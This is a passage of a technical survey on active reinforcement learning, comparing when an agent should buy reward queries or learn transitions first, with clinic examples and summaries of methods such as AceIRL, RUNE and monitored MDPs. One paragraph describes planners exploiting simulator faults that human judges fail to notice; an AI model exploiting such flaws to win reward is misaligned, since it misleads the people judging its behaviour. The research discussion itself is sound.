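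Suppose the slow treatment's first-visit reward is 0.05 higher than the fast one's, a check-up at the second visit is worth 0.9, and treating a remaining fever with the fast treatment is worth 0.2. The clinic buys evaluations of the first visit and picks the slow treatment. But the fast treatment increases the share of patients who go on to the check-up by 20 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.14 per patient. The clinic therefore loses 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.09 per patient, or £900, and further evaluations of the first visit would only make it more confident in the wrong choice.

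An error like this is easy to make with little data. After ten patients on each treatment, there is about a 24% chance that the fast one will have cleared no more fevers than the slow one. That chance falls to about 4% after 40 patients on each. An agent that stops exploring as soon as a reward looks irrelevant may therefore stop too early.

Wrong dynamics can also distort what an agent learns from the answers it gets. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse an agent that has to infer the true state from observations and a learned model. Suppose a nurse can record temperatures but can't tell whether an infection has gone. Doctors compare two treatments and care only about curing the infection. The first cures 60% of patients and the second 50%, but the clinic's model predicts 80% for the first.

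The doctors' preferences reflect a difference of 10 percentage points in cure rates, but the clinic thinks the difference is 30. It will therefore conclude that a cure is worth only a third of its true value, and more comparisons will bring the estimate closer to that wrong number. If the clinic later weighs cures against side effects, it will give cures too little weight.

Zolnouri and Cayci trace this kind of error from the dynamics model to the agent's beliefs about hidden states, and then to its reward estimates. Their bound on the final error has three parts. One shrinks as people answer more comparisons, one depends on the accuracy of the dynamics model, and one comes from a technical adjustment that keeps the estimate stable. As with the bound behind SURE, some error remains however many answers the agent buys.

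Errors can also build up over an episode, because the agent uses each belief to calculate the next. If a wrong model adds an error of at most ε to the beliefs at each step, the expected total after t steps is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi),$$

provided that α is less than 1. Here α is unrelated to the confidence width in SURE's bound. $\kappa_P$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states after the same action, and $\kappa_\Phi$ is the corresponding overlap between the observations that two states produce. With ε = 0.01, the total stays below 0.02 if α is 0.5 and below 0.1 if α is 0.9.

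The condition on α is strict. If $\kappa_\Phi$ is 0.5, any two states must share more than 60% of their next-state probabilities, so the effect of the agent's earlier position must fade quickly. If an action always leads from two states to two different places, $\kappa_P$ is 0 and α can't be below 1. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the Forks or other deterministic environments in which the agent's position depends on its earlier choices.

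People judging simulated clips may also not notice when a clip shows something that could never happen. If a simulator lets a car pass through a barrier, the judge may approve of the shortcut, and a planner that looks for high reward will tend to find it. In the racing game, Reddy and colleagues had to restrict their search considerably because it kept producing trajectories that people couldn't understand. *RENEW* (2026) studies the related problem of how to use preferences to repair a learned simulator whose errors an agent exploits. Judgements about reward alone won't correct a fault in the simulator, so the agent needs either feedback on the simulator itself or more experience of the real transitions.

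## When is learning the transitions first the wrong order?

An agent that is uncertain about its transition model can always collect more experience, but it can collect far too much because most transitions are irrelevant to its task.

Suppose the clinic is considering a new drug with twelve dosing schedules. Learning how each schedule affects fevers takes 40 patients, or 480 in total. If doctors evaluate the first five patients, at a total cost of £25,000, and find that the drug damages the liver at any dose, the clinic can drop it without treating the other 475.

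Querying rewards on arrival saves more in larger environments. Suppose an agent has ten actions, each leading to a different room, and the first use of each action costs 0.5. Each room's reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability. An agent that tries every action before querying any rewards spends 5 on exploration. An agent that queries each room on arrival can stop at the first reward of 1, after about two tries on average, so it spends about 1 on exploration. Both agents need about two queries. With a hundred actions, exploration costs the first agent 50 and the second still about 1. Exploring first has no benefit here because the agent already knows that its actions lead to different rooms.

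Reward-free exploration has a similar drawback for an agent with a single task. Preparing for every reward function can take S times as many episodes as learning for one, and the agent never uses most of that preparation.

### Using rewards to choose which transitions to learn

Krueger and colleagues argued that an agent can use the transitions to work out which rewards matter, but it can also use the rewards to work out which transitions matter. Epshteyn, Vogel and DeJong (2008) had already built an algorithm on this second idea, in a paper also called *Active Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent starts with an expert's rough model of both the transitions and the rewards, and has to decide which parts to check. In their example, a surveillance helicopter should stay away from the ground whether low flight carries a 90% or a 95% risk of a crash, but the probability of getting a good photograph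 from a given angle could easily change the best route.

The *sensitivity* of an action in a given state depends on how far its transition probabilities would have to move, with the rest of the model fixed, before the current best policy stopped being best. The shorter this distance, the higher the sensitivity. The agent samples the most sensitive actions first.

Suppose that in the clinic's model, the fast treatment clears 70% of fevers and the slow one 50%. The slow treatment's first-visit reward is 0.05 higher, and a patient who returns without a fever is worth 0.7 more at the second visit than one who still has it. The fast treatment is then better by 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.09. It stops being better if its true clearance rate is below about 57%, so the distance is about 0.13. A third treatment has the same first-visit reward as the fast one but clears only 20% of fevers in the model. Its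 true rate would have to be 0.5 higher than that before the clinic should choose it, so the clinic can leave it until last.

In the clinic, each policy's value is a straight-line function of the probability in question, so one calculation finds the crossing point. If an agent can return to the same state, the value may curve. The algorithm then starts from an extreme probability, finds the best policy there, approximates that policy's value and the current policy's value by straight lines, and moves to the point where the lines cross. It repeats this until it reaches the edge of the region where the current policy is best. Epshteyn and colleagues prove that the search reaches that edge when values are straight lines, as they are in environments where the agent can never revisit a state. In other environments, the search could in principle cycle forever.

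The test problems included a car on a steep hill, a pole on a moving cart and a pizza delivery route, with up to 5,832 states. In each test, the real world was the expert's model with all its transition probabilities randomly altered. The agent then corrected its model one action at a time, using 10,000 samples for each. Averaged over 100 such worlds, checking actions in order of sensitivity gave better policies in every problem than checking them in random order. The same was true when the rewards were altered instead. In a sailing problem with a whirlpool divided into ten bands, the sensitivity order helped when the whirlpool had a current and made little difference when it had none.

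These agents could try any action in any state without first reaching it, so the results don't count the steps needed to reach the states worth checking. The method also accounts for only one error at a time. If the fast treatment actually clears 63% of fevers and the slow one 57%, neither error alone would change the clinic's choice, but together they make the slow treatment better.

The sensitivity calculation also needs rewards. If the agent expects the same reward everywhere, all policies look equally good, and it can't use sensitivity to choose which transitions to check. It has to pay to observe some rewards before it can focus its exploration this way. But an agent that knows nothing about the transitions can't yet tell which rewards to pay for.

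### Letting each kind of knowledge guide the other

One way out is to alternate. Lindner and colleagues' method, information-directed reward learning, does this through its list of candidate policies. It draws several reward functions from the agent's current beliefs and finds a good policy for each. If beliefs about rewards are Gaussian, the best question q for comparing two of these policies, π₁ and π₂, is the one that leaves the least uncertainty about the difference in their returns:

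$$q^* = \arg\min_q \operatorname{Var}\big[G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2)\,\big|\,\text{answer to } q\big],$$

where G is a policy's return. In the example of the robot collecting food, suppose one route adds an apple and the other adds corn, and the agent's beliefs about all the foods have variance 1. The difference starts with a variance of 2. Asking about the apple reduces it to 1. Both routes collect the cherry, so asking about it normally changes nothing. But if the robot believes that tastes for cherries and apples have a correlation of 0.8, the answer about the cherry reduces the variance to 1.36.

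If the cherry is on the robot's way and the apple is not, the weaker question could be the better one to buy. The rule can't reflect this, because Lindner and colleagues assume that interacting with the environment is cheap and only queries are expensive. In some of their tests, the method drew its questions from the behaviour of the candidate policies, so earlier answers about rewards also influenced which parts of the environment the agent visited. Their results for the swimming and four-legged robots compare ways of choosing questions, so they don't show whether the agent should have finished exploring first.

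*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) comes closer to that comparison with AceIRL, a method for an agent that infers rewards from an expert's recommended actions. In the paper's example, four paths lead to different objects, including a carrot and a treasure. The expert may recommend the path to the carrot even though the treasure is worth more, because the treasure is very hard to reach. If the treasure is worth five carrots but the agent would reach it only one time in ten, the carrot is the better goal. An agent that doesn't know the transitions can't tell whether the expert recommended the carrot for this reason or because the carrot is worth more.

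For some kinds of query, the agent needs the transitions just to interpret the answers. AceIRL learns the transitions and the reward together, since each visit to a state reveals a transition and the expert's recommendation there. It keeps an upper limit on its reward error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits, and searches for an exploration policy that should most reduce the resulting error in value.

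A simpler version, which the researchers call greedy, tries to reduce the error for every possible policy and closely follows Kaufmann and colleagues' algorithm for reward-free exploration. The full version considers only policies that could still be optimal, and also predicts how much the next batch of episodes will reduce its uncertainty. These are the average numbers of samples each method needed to bring its shortfall below 40% of the gap between the best and worst policies:

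| Environment | Random exploration | Greedy version | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 17,840 | 24,180 | **10,780** |
| Double Chain | 23,640 | 16,240 | **11,580** |
| Chain | 161 | 153 | **142** |
| Gridworld | **45** | 46 | 48 |

In Four Paths, the full version needed fewer than half as many samples as the greedy one. This supports using partial knowledge of rewards to narrow exploration, though some of the gain came from predicting the effect of a whole batch. With 200 episodes per batch instead of the 50 used for the first two rows, the greedy version needed 52,000 samples and the full version 16,160. Narrowing the search gave no benefit in the gridworld. The expert's advice was free in these tests, so the numbers measure exploration and not the cost of queries.

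### Exploring where the reward model is unsure

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to neural networks. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models on the same comparisons between clips. The agent then learns from the total

$$\bar r(s,a) + \beta_t\,\sigma_r(s,a),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the three predictions and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. If the models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for an action, $\sigma_r$ is about 0.24. The weight $\beta_t$ starts at 0.05, so the bonus is only about 0.012, and it shrinks as training continues. The agent therefore spends a little more time where people's answers have not yet settled what a good action is, and later clips are more likely to show that behaviour.

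RUNE and bonuses based on the transitions alone all sped up learning, but RUNE sped it up most in every task where they were compared. The transition-based bonuses rewarded the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, for finding places where several dynamics models disagreed, or for predicting the next state badly. A simulated robot arm had to open doors, close windows and do similar tasks, with a program in place of the human judge.

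RUNE also reduced the number of comparisons the robot needed. In all six tasks where the researchers added it to PEBBLE, the robot did at least as well with half as many comparisons as with PEBBLE alone. For instance, when sweeping an object into a hole, the robot succeeded 90% of the time after 5,000 comparisons with RUNE, and 80% of the time after 10,000 without it. Each figure averages only five runs, and in some tasks the results varied widely between runs. In the door-unlocking task, RUNE's success rate was 80% with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

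The experiments suggest exploring briefly without rewards, then using the answers to guide exploration. They don't show that the robot should have asked before exploring at all, since RUNE keeps PEBBLE's reward-free practice, which lasted 9,000 steps here. Until someone has answered a question, there are no trained reward models whose disagreement could guide exploration.

### Collecting a batch before asking

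Asking after every episode requires a person to be available throughout training. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025), the agent alternates between collecting episodes and asking about them in batches. Rewards are weighted sums of known features. In each round, the agent draws possible weights from its current beliefs, trains a policy for them, and records one episode from that policy and one from a reference policy. It asks about the recorded pairs only once they could increase its information about the weights by a fixed proportion.

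The agent then uses *D-optimal design*, a method from statistics, to pick which pairs to show people. If x is the difference between the two episodes' feature totals, an answer adds $xx^\top$ to a matrix V that records the agent's information. The agent repeatedly picks the pair that most increases the determinant of V, and may pick the same pair again. It stops once the determinant is as large as it would have been if it had asked about every pair once.

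Suppose there are two features and V starts with a diagonal entry of 2 for each, so its determinant is 2 × 2 = 4. Of ten pairs of episodes, one differs by 2 on the first feature, one differs by 2 on the second, and eight differ by 0.5 on the first. Asking about all ten would raise the entries to 8 and 6, for a determinant of 48. Asking twice about the first pair and once about the second would raise them to 10 and 6, for a determinant of 60, so three questions are enough.

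On a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, with computer-generated preferences, this version performed best and needed far fewer comparisons than versions that asked about every pair. No agent in the test explored fully before asking for comparisons.

The theory does allow a rough comparison with exploring first. REGIME's bound on human judgements is of order κ²D²/ε². Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a bound of order κD³/ε² for a version of their method that asks in every round. Here D is again the number of features, and κ grows quickly with the largest possible difference in total reward. With five features and total rewards of at most 1, the bounds are about equal. With total rewards of up to 5, REGIME's is about 30 times as large. But both are upper limits with their constants left out, and the newer bound doesn't count the experience the agent needs to train a policy in every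 round. The newer bound shows that an agent can mix asking with exploration without needing many more judgements, but it doesn't show that mixing costs less overall.

### Paying for rewards and transitions together

Sometimes a single paid query reveals both the reward and the next state. *Ask to Learn* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital with old patient records and access to a simulator. For each query, the hospital picks a patient's condition and the stage of treatment, a model of a physician picks the treatment, and the simulator returns the treatment's reward and the patient's next condition. The hospital can't learn transitions without queries, so it gains nothing by postponing them and only has to decide which conditions and stages to query.

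Zhang and colleagues calculate how much an answer about each state-action pair helps to compare two policies, π and π′. If the answer is a reward r and a next state s′, its influence on the estimated difference between the policies is

$$\Psi(r,s') = \big(d^\pi-d^{\pi'}\big)r + d^\pi V^\pi(s') - d^{\pi'}V^{\pi'}(s').$$

Here each d is a policy's occupancy of the pair, and V(s′) is the expected reward from s′ onwards. The first term is the difference in occupancy that already determined which rewards matter. The other terms determine which transitions matter, because they vary a lot when the policies use the pair differently and some next states are much better than others. Let Γ be the variance of Ψ for a pair and N the number of answers about it. The uncertainty of the comparison is then roughly the sum of Γ/N over all pairs, so queries should go to pairs with large Γ and little existing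 data.

In the comparison between "fast, then fast" and "slow, then fast" at the clinic, suppose all rewards are 0 or 1, first-visit rewards average about one half, a check-up averages 0.9, and treating a remaining fever averages 0.2. At the first visit, the reward contributes 0.25 to Γ for either treatment, and the next state contributes 0.10 for the fast treatment and 0.12 for the slow one. The second-visit pairs have a Γ of only 0.004 for check-ups and 0.006 for remaining fevers. A clinic that had no earlier data and could choose the treatment itself should therefore use about 90% of its queries on the first visit.

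If the clinic already knew from the nurse's free readings how often each treatment clears a fever, only the reward contributions would remain. By the same calculation, it could then reach the same precision with about 28% fewer paid queries.

In this setting, the learner can't choose the treatment. If the physician model never picks a particular treatment in some condition, more queries won't improve the hospital's knowledge of that treatment there. The algorithm checks for this and stops when further queries can't achieve the accuracy the user asked for. Otherwise, in each round it discards policies that are clearly too poor and directs the next queries towards comparisons that are still close.

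In three simulated problems, a practical version of the algorithm certified a nearly optimal policy after about 10,000 queries. Two simpler ways of allocating queries, one uniform and one based on how well the existing data covered each state, needed 5 to 22 times as many. The difference was largest in a problem where uniform allocation used nearly all its queries on states with no decision left to make.

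On real data about how cancer cells responded to two drugs, the practical version needed about 6,000 queries, roughly a third as many as the alternatives. With cancers weighted by how common they are, it used over half its queries on colorectal cancer, where the drugs were nearly tied. Lung cancer had the largest weight, at 42%, but received few queries because one drug was clearly better. This test involved only one decision per patient, so there were no transitions to learn.

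Only the practical version achieved the overall saving of 3 to 22 times. In the simulations, the version that follows the proofs needed 16 to 44 times as many queries as the practical one. Even so, coverage-based allocation performed poorly because it learns about an environment evenly, without considering which decisions are close.

### When the next state has a price

Some agents see every reward for free but have to pay to find out what state they are in. For example, a doctor may need an expensive laboratory test to see whether an infection has gone. In the two-room example, knowing the transitions is worthless to such an agent. It can try L and R, compare the rewards, and keep the better one, so it has no reason to pay to find out which room R led to.

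The next state is worth observing if it affects what the agent should do next. Suppose 30% of the clinic's patients are still infected at the second visit. A check-up is worth 0.9 to a patient who has recovered and nothing to one who is infected. Further treatment is worth 0.5 to a recovered patient and 0.2 to an infected one. Without a test, the clinic's best choice is to give everyone a check-up, which is worth 0.63 on average. With a test, it can treat the infected patients and give the others a check-up, which raises the average to 0.69. The test is therefore worth 0.06, or £600, per patient.

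The clinic has to buy this test again for every patient, even when it knows that 30% will be infected. But if transitions are deterministic, knowing them lets the agent work out its next state without a measurement.

Bellinger and colleagues' agent learns to make this switch. At each step it picks an action and decides whether to measure the result. If it doesn't measure, it draws a next state from its own transition model and continues as if that state were correct. The researchers give actions that include a measurement slightly higher starting values, so the agent measures often at first. As its model improves, predicting the next state works as well as measuring it and costs less. In a deterministic chain of states, the agent stopped paying for measurements within 30 episodes.

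The results were less impressive elsewhere. On a deterministic frozen lake, the agent averaged 18.5 steps and 10.5 measurements per episode, while ordinary Q-learning took 14.0 steps and measured at each. The longer route was acceptable there because steps had no direct cost. In a taxi problem, a step cost 1 and a measurement only 0.01. The agent took 15.3 steps instead of 14.8 and made 12.1 measurements, so by these averages the extra half-step cost far more than the agent saved by measuring less. When the ice was slippery, the agent needed about 1,000 episodes before it started relying on its own predictions.

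If both the reward and the next state have a price, learning transitions first becomes less attractive. In the two-room example, let m be the price of seeing where R leads. An agent that queries rewards first never needs to pay it. If X pays nothing, R can't be worse than L, so the agent can switch to R without knowing where it goes. The condition for learning transitions first, previously d < 2(1 − p)c, becomes

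$$d + 2m < 2(1-p)c.$$

Learning transitions first was best in two cases in the earlier table, by only 0.5 in each. It loses that advantage if seeing the next state costs more than 0.5.

The roles reverse if the agent knows the rewards and has to pay to observe the transitions. For example, an engineer may know how to score a design but need an expensive simulation to see what each adjustment does. Each run is a *transition query*, a paid request to see where one action leads from a chosen state. Epshteyn and colleagues' sensitivity order fits this problem well, since their agent also starts out knowing the rewards and can test any state directly. Learning all the transitions before considering the rewards would waste money, just as querying every reward before learning which ones matter would.

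### When the agent has to make rewards visible

Sometimes paying isn't enough for an agent to see a reward. In a *monitored Markov decision process*, whether the agent sees the reward depends on a second process, the monitor, which has its own states, actions, costs and transitions. The monitor might be a camera with a battery, or a supervisor who walks between rooms. The agent can't observe its first reward until it has found out how to switch on the camera or where the supervisor is.

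In a simple example from Parisi and colleagues, a corridor has a small coin at one end and a large one at the other. The agent sees a coin's value only while a monitor is on, and it loses 1 for each step the monitor is on. Pushing a button turns the monitor on. The agent has to learn this one transition before it can learn anything about the coins, but it doesn't need to learn the rest of the corridor first.

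An optimistic agent that has learned how the button works still goes straight to the nearer, smaller coin every time, because it expects both coins to be equally good and pushing the button appears only to reduce its total reward. This can happen even when rewards elsewhere are visible. If every empty square carries a penalty that grows with its distance from the large coin, the agent still prefers the small coin because reaching it ends the penalties sooner. Posterior sampling also fails if pushing the button is a bad action in every world the agent considers possible.

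Parisi and colleagues' solution separates exploring from earning reward. The agent counts its visits to each combination of environment state, monitor state and action, and takes the least-visited combination as a goal. If that combination has N visits after t steps, the agent heads for it whenever

$$\frac{\log t}{N} > \bar\beta,$$

where $\bar\beta$ is a fixed threshold. Otherwise it takes the action that currently looks best. With a threshold of 1, the agent wants at least 10 visits to every combination after 10,000 steps and 14 after a million, so exploration takes up less and less of its time. Collecting a coin with the monitor on counts separately from collecting it with the monitor off, so the agent will eventually push the button even though doing so looks like a mistake.

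To reach its goals, the agent uses estimates of how often it will visit each combination, which it can learn without seeing any rewards. The researchers prove that it eventually learns an optimal policy if it can reach every combination and each reward is visible under some condition of the monitor. In their tests on small environments, with and without hidden rewards, the agent did better than existing exploration methods. But visiting every combination takes many steps. A monitor with two states and two actions multiplies the number of combinations by four, and the rule gives a combination the same priority whether or not it could affect the best policy.

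The agent may never be able to observe some rewards. Kazemipour and colleagues' 2025 algorithm allows for this by assuming that such rewards are as low as they could be and looking for the policy that does best in that worst case. It learned faster than earlier methods on their benchmarks, and faster still when the agent already knew how the monitor worked.

Suppose the clinic can treat a patient itself, for a known reward of 0.3, or refer the patient to a hospital that never reports back. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a clinic that plans for the worst case values a referral at 0 and keeps the patient. A Bayes-optimal clinic that considers every value equally likely expects 0.5 and refers the patient, but it never finds out whether that was right. Learning where referred patients go next can't help the clinic choose which rewards to query, because it can't query any at the hospital. It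 can improve the decision to refer only if some patients return to places where the clinic can see their results, or if the clinic has reason to believe that where patients go indicates how well they are doing.
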